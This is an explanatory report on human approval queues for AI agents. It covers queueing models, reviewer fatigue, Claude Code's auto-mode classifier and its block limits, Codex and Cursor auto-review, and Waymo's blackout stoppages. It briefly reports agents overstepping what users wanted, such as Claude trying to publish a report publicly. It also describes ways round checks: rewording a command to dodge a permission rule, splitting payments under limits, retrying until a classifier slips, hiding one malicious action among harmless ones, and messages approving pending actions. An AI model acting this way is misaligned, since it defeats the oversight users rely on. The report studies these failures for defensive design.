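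The usual remedy is *ageing*, which raises a request's priority as it waits. A simple version treats each urgent request as if it had arrived two hours earlier. Only urgent requests filed within two hours after a routine one can then overtake it. Their number is limited, so reviewers eventually reach the routine request.

Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, study a version in which patients gain priority at different speeds. In one of their examples, a single server handles three almost equally common classes, which gain 3, 2 and 1 points per unit of time, and is busy 99.9% of the time. If each case takes ten minutes, their formulas give roughly these mean times from arrival to completion:

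| Class | Strict priority | Ageing |
|---|---|---|
| high | 25 minutes | 90 hours |
| middle | 55 minutes | 140 hours |
| low | 500 hours | 270 hours |

Ageing roughly halves the wait for the lowest class, but it makes the most urgent patients wait almost four days. It can't shorten the average wait across all classes, since the server works no faster. Oz and colleagues therefore suggest using ageing among the higher classes and always serving the lowest class last. In one simulation, they let the load jump from 70% to 99.9% under ageing, and all three queues became long. After they switched to strict priorities, only the lowest class still had a long queue.

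Ageing by speed also allows starvation if the overload is severe. Suppose 20 urgent requests arrive per hour and the shop's reviewers decide 12. After *t* hours, the oldest urgent request has waited 0.4*t* hours and, at 3 points an hour, has 1.2*t* points. A routine request gains 1 point an hour and can't have more than *t*, so the reviewers never reach it. Oz and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the queue would be stable if any one class disappeared. The fixed head start of two hours prevents starvation without that assumption.

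Letting requests expire also keeps the queue finite, by dropping cases. *Convergence to Equilibrium States for Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment* (2013) proves that, in a model that treats customers as a continuous flow, even an overloaded queue settles into an equilibrium if its customers give up after a while. If the shop refuses every request that nobody has opened within two hours, about one in 13 expires. But the other 12 also wait almost two hours, because the backlog grows until requests start to expire. Turning requests away as soon as the queue is too long would reject about as many and spare the rest most of the wait.

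If demand keeps growing, reviewers get to a smaller and smaller share of the requests. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, derives this for a queue with a fixed cap. If the shop's 13 requests an hour doubled every year while its staff stayed the same, reviewers would decide 92% of them now, 46% after a year and 23% after two.

### Tying the escalation rule to the staff

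*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for controlling agents in regulated businesses, requires developers to decide who will answer escalations when they write the escalation rules, a step they often omit. Each rule must state a reversibility window, which is how long the action can still be undone without growing costs. The developer then calculates the expected wait for a reviewer with the Erlang-C formula and compares it with this window.

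If the wait is too long, the business can add reviewers, change the rule, or forbid the action. When no reviewer can handle a request in time, SARC refuses it. Besanson argues that allowing the action would make the escalation rule meaningless whenever there are too many requests to review. In the paper's main example, an agent that wants to place an order of 50,000 euros or more must wait for a manager, and the system refuses the order if no manager handles it within 600 seconds.

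Comparing the window with the *mean* wait is too lenient, though. Suppose two managers, who also take ten minutes per case, get eight such orders an hour. The mean wait is 8 minutes, so they pass the test. But in the same queueing model, 27% of orders wait more than ten minutes before anyone opens them, and about 60% have no decision after ten minutes because the review takes time too. The true share without a decision would be somewhat lower because expired orders leave the queue, but it can't fall below 37%, the share of reviews that alone take more than ten minutes in this model. A better test would require, say, 95% of requests to get a *decision* within the window.

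Besanson lists a stricter rule, which makes the agent escalate earlier, as a remedy for long waits, but the paper also points out that a stricter rule sends more requests to the queue and lengthens the wait. Escalating earlier helps if it gives reviewers more time for the same requests, but it makes the problem worse if they also get more requests.

### When the AI becomes less reliable

The right number of escalations can change from one hour to the next. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) model a system that scores each task for risk and either handles it or sends it to a person. The system's reliability can drift, for example because fraudsters change their methods, and the same score then means a higher expected loss.

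In Wang and Rachev's model, as in the model by Saketos and colleagues, the policy that minimizes losses escalates less as the queue grows. Wang and Rachev add that when the AI drifts and becomes less reliable, the system should escalate at lower risk scores, even though this lengthens the queue. This rule holds only if drift increases losses from errors more than it increases losses from congestion. Wang and Rachev assume this condition, and checking it requires solving the model first.

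The test of the policy simulated 10,000 minutes of content moderation, with ten posts a minute and five moderators. Drift began after 20 minutes on average, lasted about five minutes, and doubled the penalty for errors.

| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| adjusts to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| adjusts to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

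The full policy cut costs by 55% compared with the fixed threshold, but almost all of that came from adjusting to the queue. Reacting to drift cut costs by only another 3.5%, although it nearly halved the severe errors. The fixed threshold also looks like a weak baseline. The paper says it caused "massive queues", but its average queue of 0.22 suggests that it hardly escalated anything. The paper also gives the five moderators' combined capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, but at 1.2 posts a minute each they can handle only 6.

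Suppose a company requires a person to review every task above a certain risk. The most useful result for such a rule is a theorem that if the average number of these reviews exceeds what the staff can do, no policy can follow the rule and keep the queue finite. For example, the company might need 9 reviews an hour normally and 20 during drift, and have two reviewers who can do 12 an hour between them. If drift takes up 20% of the time, the average is 11.2 and the reviewers can just keep up, though the backlog grows by eight an hour while the drift lasts. If drift takes up 30%, the average is 12.3 and the backlog grows without limit. Wang and Rachev conclude that the company then has to hire people or turn work away.

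### When many agents ask at once

The Erlang-C formula assumes that requests arrive independently. That is reasonable for customers returning different pairs of shoes, but not for agents that react to the same event. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how many agents can make the same decision at the same moment because they respond to a common signal. The risk is greater if the agents use the same model.

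Suppose the shop's agents send 60 requests a day, or 2.5 an hour around the clock. With two reviewers, the formula predicts a mean wait of about half a minute. But if a bank's systems fail and all 60 requests arrive together, the reviewers need five hours to clear them, and the mean wait is almost two and a half hours. The daily average is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict the wait. A power cut in San Francisco caused a similar surge when many of Waymo's robotaxis requested help from remote staff at about the same time.

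Bartolucci and Vivo note that Kingman's approximation can correct the formula for irregular arrivals. For a single reviewer, it multiplies the wait by (*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²)/2, where *c*ₐ measures how much the gaps between requests vary and *c*ₛ how much the review times vary. Both are 1 in the standard model. If the gaps vary three times as much, the wait is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 times as long. The approximation still treats each gap as independent of the one before, so it can't represent an outage that keeps producing requests until somebody fixes it.

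Correlation also makes sharing reviewers less useful. A shared pool helps mainly because one team's busy hour often coincides with another's quiet one, and that benefit disappears if every team's agents ask at once. The shop would need ten reviewers to clear the 60 requests within an hour, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Simulating the worst plausible event is probably a better guide to staffing than any formula based on averages.

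### Tired and habituated reviewers

A longer queue means a longer wait, and it may also make the decisions worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines this with 125 actions a coding agent might propose, many chosen to be difficult. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated every action that scored above a threshold and allowed the rest.

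The reviewer in this study is a formula. After ℓ reviews, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))**

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | The same if the system escalates everything |
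|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was worse than escalating about two thirds of them, because the less risky actions left reviewers with less attention for the more dangerous ones. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions, but with 250 it succeeded about 80% of the time.

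This is a modelling study, and Turan says the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to real people. The result also depends on the model letting actions run when the system doesn't escalate them. If the system refused those actions instead, fewer escalations would let fewer dangerous actions through but would also block more safe ones. The results are therefore a reason to limit the reviewers' load, but not necessarily to let more actions run without review.

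Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their experts, also simulated, warm up before they tire. One starts at 90% accuracy, rises to 100%, and eventually sinks to 70%. When the AI did the same share of the work, a system that accounted for the expert's past workload made more accurate decisions than systems that ignored it. The paper also mentions a real radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical.

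*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. The median time from a proposal to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which would fit a growing backlog.

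The agents may have improved during those months, in which case approving more of their work was sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality and say they can't establish a cause. They found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they looked less closely.

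Reviewers can have good reason to check less even when they aren't tired. Bartolucci and Vivo prove that someone who wants to minimise total costs should examine fewer AI outputs, and spend less time on each, as the queue grows, because every minute spent on one case delays all the others. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had switched approvals off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. This eliminates the queue, but it also removes the protection that review provides.

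### What each remedy costs

*Fewer triggers* shorten the queue immediately. If the refund agent's requests fell from 10 an hour to 5, the mean wait would fall from 23 minutes to about 2. The effect on safety depends on why there are fewer requests. If the spending limit rises from 100 to 200 dollars, nobody checks refunds between those amounts, and fraudsters can learn the new limit. Besanson suggests telling the agent the rules so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. This doesn't reduce safety as long as the monitor still checks every action, although an agent that knows the limit might learn to split its payments to stay under it.

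*Triage* reserves reviewers for the cases that need them most. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which sending people only selected cases caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour than sending them everything, with the same rate of false alarms. This result comes from a single comparison at a single setting. Under triage, nobody sees a dangerous case that the software has rated harmless. Most alarms are also false when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1% of the others, reviewers get about ten false alarms for each real one.

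Under a strict approval rule, triage can change only the order of the queue. The shop's reviewers still have to decide every large refund, so the least urgent ones may wait a very long time or never be reviewed. Ageing, which raises a request's priority the longer it waits, limits this but makes urgent cases wait longer.

*Load limits* protect review quality. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person and period, and tracking how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each case, and how many planted errors they catch. The drawbacks of a limit depend on how the system handles requests above it. Approving or refusing them automatically has the same drawbacks as doing so after a timeout. If the system instead pauses the agents until the queue is shorter, the approval rule holds and no request is lost, but all the paused agents' work is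 delayed.

Reid and colleagues suggest pausing low-priority agents. This seems the best of the three for the refund agent, since a late refund does little harm. It would be a poor choice for the security agent that has found a hacked computer, or for a vehicle on a road, because waiting is dangerous in both cases.

*More staff* is the only remedy here that shortens the wait without giving up any reviews. At 10 requests an hour, a third reviewer would cut the mean wait from 23 minutes to about 2. At 13 an hour, a third reviewer would stop the backlog from growing and bring the mean wait to about 6 minutes. Spreading the work also reduces fatigue. Under Turan's formula, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 who handles 100 requests catches on average 56% of the dangerous ones, while four such reviewers with 25 requests each catch them all. Real reviewers miss things even when fresh, so the gain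 would be smaller in practice.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if they check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a fault. Habituation can also affect a large team. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

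Staffing costs also grow with the number of agents, and a company can double its agents far more easily than its reviewers. Better agents may ease this problem. In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) simulated software teams in 432 scenarios in which people had to supervise the agents and help when they got stuck. Highly capable agents needed less supervision and usually made the team cheaper than one without agents, while weak agents gave no consistent advantage. If each agent needs half as much help per task, the same reviewers can support twice as many agents, provided the agents don't all need help at the same time.

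## How do deployed software agents stop, wait and resume?

Coding agents write and run programs on a developer's computer. Their makers document what happens after an agent is stopped, and some have published figures on how often people step in. Several makers let a second AI model answer most of the requests, which leaves far fewer for people to review.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, launched in March 2026 and now the usual starting mode, a model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's documentation, an action goes through these steps:

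1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it, or force a question to the user.
2. It allows most file reading, and most edits inside the project folder, without further checks.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else. By default it blocks mass deletions in cloud storage, for example, and sending sensitive data to outside addresses.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

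In one case inside the company, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why a block doesn't automatically end the session. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If every such mistake ended the session and the mistakes were independent, a task with 500 harmless actions would have only about a 13% chance of finishing. Because the agent can continue after a block, a mistake usually leads to just one retry.

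An agent that can retry after every blocked action could retry forever, so Claude Code counts the blocked actions. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, it pauses auto mode and asks the user. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. Users can't change either limit. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session total.

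The second count covers agents that never collect three blocks in a row. An agent could attempt a forbidden action twice, read a file, attempt it twice more, and so on, but it would still reach the limit at the twentieth block. This is the method of a number that can only fall, here starting at 20 and dropping by one with each block.

Claude Code counts only blocked actions toward the limit, so an agent that keeps rereading the same files never reaches it. It also doesn't count refusals that occur because a separate safety check rejected the classifier's own request. In a very long session, wrong blocks alone can reach the limit. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, it takes about 5,000 of them on average to produce twenty wrong blocks.

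### What happens at the limit

| Setting | What Claude Code does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a person is at the computer | asks the person | the question may wait forever |
| unattended run, original rule | ends the run | the task may be unfinished |
| unattended run, current rule | refuses the action and lets the agent continue | the run may never end |
| "don't ask" mode | refuses every action that would need a question, without waiting for a limit | the run may never end |

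When a person is at the computer, auto mode gives the same guarantee as the refund agent without a timeout. While the session is running, it is always possible to reach the closed state (AG EF closed), but whether waiting always leads to closure (AG(waiting → AF closed)) depends on the person eventually answering.

Nobody is available to approve actions during an unattended run, so in Anthropic's original design, Claude Code ended the run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. This guaranteed that an agent would stop if it kept attempting blocked actions, but didn't prevent it from repeating permitted actions indefinitely. By September 2026, the rule had changed so that the agent keeps working, although the blocked action still doesn't run.

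Under the current rule, AG(waiting → AF closed) holds trivially for unattended runs because the agent never enters the waiting state. The change probably helps agents finish more tasks. For example, an agent that can't post a comment on a website may still be able to repair the program it was working on. But the rule doesn't make the run end, so a developer who needs it to end has to set a separate limit on steps, time or money.

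The original limit was also a safety measure, which Anthropic described as a backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes towards something the user wouldn't want. If each reworded attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, the probability that at least one would succeed is 14% for three attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks a dangerous action once will often block it again, but allowing unlimited attempts can only help the agent.

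The classifier can also fail to return a verdict. In many sessions it now runs on Anthropic's servers, and if no verdict comes back, Claude Code refuses the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can stop the agent's turn (the stretch of work between two messages from the user). A missing verdict therefore can't keep an action waiting indefinitely, whereas a person who doesn't reply can.

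### The classifier against human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. Once in each session, the text of a request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

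The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of the two caught the danger, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

These testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, so asking them about everything it allowed would have achieved little. The share of dangerous commands they refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline fits the fatigue and habituation described for human reviewers in general.

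The test environment may have made people careless because none of their own work was at risk, but knowing they were being watched may have made them more careful. The experiment also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. The classifier's rate of wrong blocks comes from the earlier test with an older version.

That earlier test also included 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The 13.6% describes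 people who click through requests, and a careful reviewer would presumably do much better.

Data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different kinds of task.

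The programmer Simon Willison found the general conclusion convincing. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

### A queue that moves because nobody reads

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't show that they are careless, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Responses to the planted commands are better evidence, and they suggest that many people approve requests without reading them, which is what keeps the queue moving.

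A reviewer who clicks after two seconds can answer 1,800 requests an hour, while one who reads for a minute can answer 60. The first reviewer is almost never overloaded, meets any reasonable deadline, and satisfies AG(waiting → AF closed), so all the usual signs of liveness look excellent. But none of these measures depends on whether the answers are good. To find that out, a company has to plant known errors among the requests, as Anthropic did.

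Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but people probably also pay more attention to a few large questions than to hundreds of small ones.

Many users had already emptied the approval queue by switching off permission checks. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started that way. A classifier gives more protection than having no checks, but less than requiring a person to approve every risky action, because a program now makes most of these decisions. Of the shop's three conflicting demands, the maker has dropped human approval for most actions to keep the agent moving.

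Users can still make the agent ask before particular actions. For example, they can set a rule that forces a question before every "git push", the command that uploads code to a shared project. The rule takes effect before the classifier is consulted. Anthropic warns that such a rule checks only how a command begins, so the agent can word the same upload differently and avoid the question. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

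### How rarely people are asked

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands freely. When it wants to do something outside, a second agent can review the request in the user's place. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI:

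- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. With only three questions, the user has far more time for each and is much less likely to answer out of habit. But no person checks the 713 approvals. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewing agent caught 90.3% of the actions in which Codex overstepped its task. Trębacz and colleagues say that the system is not a security guarantee and does not monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox.

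Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar classifier. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The explanation for a block goes to the agent first, and the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

Codex also aborts a turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewing agent also checks the retry and may deny it again.

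Codex's limit gives a weaker guarantee than Claude Code's, although the two look almost the same, because it doesn't cap the total number of denials. Suppose the reviewing agent denies every sixth request. Any 50 consecutive reviews then contain at most nine denials, and there are never three in a row, so Codex can go on forever. Claude Code would reach its twentieth block after 120 reviews and ask the user. Codex's moving window still detects an agent that has recently got stuck, and it has an advantage in long turns because a few scattered mistakes by the reviewer never add up to an interruption.

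### How long a pause can last

Developers who build agents with Anthropic's toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK, have to write the function that asks the user. The SDK calls this function and pauses until it returns an answer. Anthropic states that the call "can stay pending indefinitely", and another version of the documentation page adds that the SDK stops waiting only if the whole query is cancelled.

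As with the refund agent without a timeout, this wait has no time limit unless the developer adds one. For example, the function could return a refusal after ten minutes. The wait also depends on a running program, so restarting the server would lose it.

For longer waits, the developer can have the toolkit *defer* the action. The agent's turn then ends with a result marked as deferred, and the program can shut down and later continue from the saved session. This lets an agent wait over a weekend without keeping the program running.

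Other makers handle a missing answer differently. In Snowflake's toolkit for agents that work with company data, a request that needs permission fails if the developer hasn't supplied a function to answer it, according to Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input*. Letta, which makes software for agents with long-term memory, gives approval requests an identifier and documents how an application can recover the ones still pending.

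A pause can expire unintentionally, as happened with Cursor's question tool. In the forum thread *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user complained that the agent was told, after a delay that varied unpredictably, that the user had skipped a question. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. The question depended on a network connection and lost its link to the agent when that connection dropped after a period of inactivity. The user worked around the bug by having the agent ignore the message, ask again in ordinary text, and end its turn.

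| Product | Can the pause last forever? | What ends it without an answer? | What happens then? | Does it survive a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK, waiting | yes | cancelling the query | the wait ends | no, it needs the running program |
| Claude Agent SDK, deferred | yes, while the saved session exists | deleting the session | nobody can resume the action | yes |
| Codex, review by a second agent | no | a time limit on the review | Codex learns that the review timed out, which doesn't prove the action unsafe | the transcript stays on disk |
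| Cursor's question tool, with the bug | not reliably | a dropped connection | the agent is told that the user skipped the question | no, even a lost connection breaks it |
| Snowflake's toolkit, no answering function | no, there is no pause | the missing function | the request fails at once | nothing is pending |

Codex's separate message for timeouts serves the same purpose as recording a refund as "expired" instead of "refused".

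### Disputes over unanswered questions

Users disagree about what an agent should do when they don't answer. Claude Code has a tool that lets Claude ask the user to choose between options. Thariq Shihipar, who maintains it, wrote on a discussion site that many users had complained about these questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Shihipar tried a change that let Claude continue without an answer. Other users objected, and Shihipar apologised, saying that the change should have been optional from the start and announced in the changelog.

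Claude's automatic continuation after an unanswered question is now optional. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* explains that if a user sets the limit to five minutes and leaves a question open that long, Claude continues with whichever option is then selected on the screen. Each user has to turn the setting on personally, so a shared project can't impose it on a team. In June 2026, a Cursor user complained in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that Cursor's tool had skipped a question after a timeout. The user wanted an agent that waits for an answer "no matter how much time the user takes to reply".

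As with other timeout defaults, whether Claude should proceed without an answer depends on the question. It can safely choose a file name by itself, but not which of two databases to delete, and a single time limit applies equally to both. The option under the cursor is also a poor default, because the cursor only happened to rest there.

When an agent stops to ask a question, someone also has to see it. Claude Code can notify the user when a background session starts waiting for input but, according to Anthropic's guide, only while the user has the agent overview open. A user who has closed the overview could unknowingly leave an agent waiting for hours.

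An agent can also resume on an answer that no person gave. Until a fix in June 2026, Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input, so these messages could approve a pending action, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*. The classifier also blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to its own window, which could have the same effect. Unless the log shows who or what answered, such a case looks like a request that a person answered promptly.

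### What studies of real use have found

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. A model classified the reasons for 500,000 cases in which Claude stopped its own work and 500,000 in which people interrupted it.

Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation in only 11%. A stopping rule that covers only dangerous actions therefore accounts for a small share of an agent's stops. Missing passwords block an agent just as missing permission does, and a default cannot supply them.

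People interrupted Claude most often to provide missing information or corrections (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some of these were probably livelocks that no automatic check had caught, but the category also includes agents that were just slow.

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, gives the rates as 16.4% of turns for clarification requests and 7.1% for interruptions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments, and that some of the questions may be unnecessary.

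People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let Claude work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more corrections.

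This kind of supervision is live by design and has no review queue, because the agent doesn't wait for anyone. But its safety depends on somebody watching at the right moment, and interrupting the agent doesn't help if it has already done something irreversible. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, only 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, which supports requiring approval only for those actions.

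*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. It identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the work starts, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Only some of this involves an agent that halts and waits. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and used shortcuts such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and all were regular users in well-equipped organisations, so the results may not apply to less experienced people.

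Neither study measured how long agents wait for an answer, and the figures from OpenAI and Cursor count interruptions, not waiting time. Anthropic measured how long Claude works before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. These times don't include any wait for the user, which would begin when Claude stops.

The closest figure comes from the study of 400 code reviewers, in which agents' work waited several hours for review. Those agents had already finished their tasks, so their waits are weak evidence of how quickly people answer an urgent question from an agent halted partway through. A maker could fill this gap by recording when each question appears, when a person first opens it and when the person answers. The records would need to include questions that nobody answered, because leaving them out would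 make the waits look shorter than they are.

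## What happened when Waymo's cars stopped and waited for remote staff?

A coding agent that waits for an answer usually delays only its own task, but a robotaxi that waits can block a road. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco led many of Waymo's robotaxis to ask remote staff for help at about the same time. The staff fell behind, and some cars stayed stopped at junctions until somebody answered.

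### The blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and they had worked in smaller outages.

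In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) adds that a car waits until a remote worker deals with its request. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings give the following times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them. |
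| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to call cars back because its own buildings have lost power. |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo's hotline to move that car. |
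| 5:55 pm | City staff call again to ask when a team will arrive. Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city gets its largest number of reports about driverless cars. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. The calls averaged five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes, with the dispatcher mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly and, according to The Voice of San Francisco, got through almost at once, a way around the queue that works only while few people use it.

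SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency believes its staff were too busy to record many other incidents.

### Cars or stoppages?

Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stoppages. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so some must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, instead refer to more than 1,500 confused or stalled robotaxis.

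The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that its count may include cars stuck in ordinary congestion, and that only a manual review could establish whether each car needed help. There were therefore probably fewer than 1,593 long waits for confirmation at dark traffic lights. The figure also excludes shorter waits. At the minimum of two minutes each, the 1,593 stoppages add up to 53 hours.

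Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Its figures don't show how often cars got stuck at these signals, because many of the 1,593 stoppages may have happened elsewhere. They also don't show how well the cars manage alone, because Waymo doesn't say how many of the crossings needed a person's confirmation.

In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 needed manual retrieval. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the number was 62, while SFCTA reports at least 63. Some of these cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move, but SFMTA found records of at least four such incidents.

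At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, it disclosed the number of stoppages but not how long they lasted.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for about 43 cars. Some news reports wrongly suggest that 70 is the total number of employees. The workers answer questions, and the car's software can accept or reject their advice. They don't watch the cars continuously or steer them.

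Whether one person for 43 cars is enough depends on how often each car requests help and how long each answer takes. Waymo publishes neither figure. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often remote workers help their cars, and all seven refused to say.

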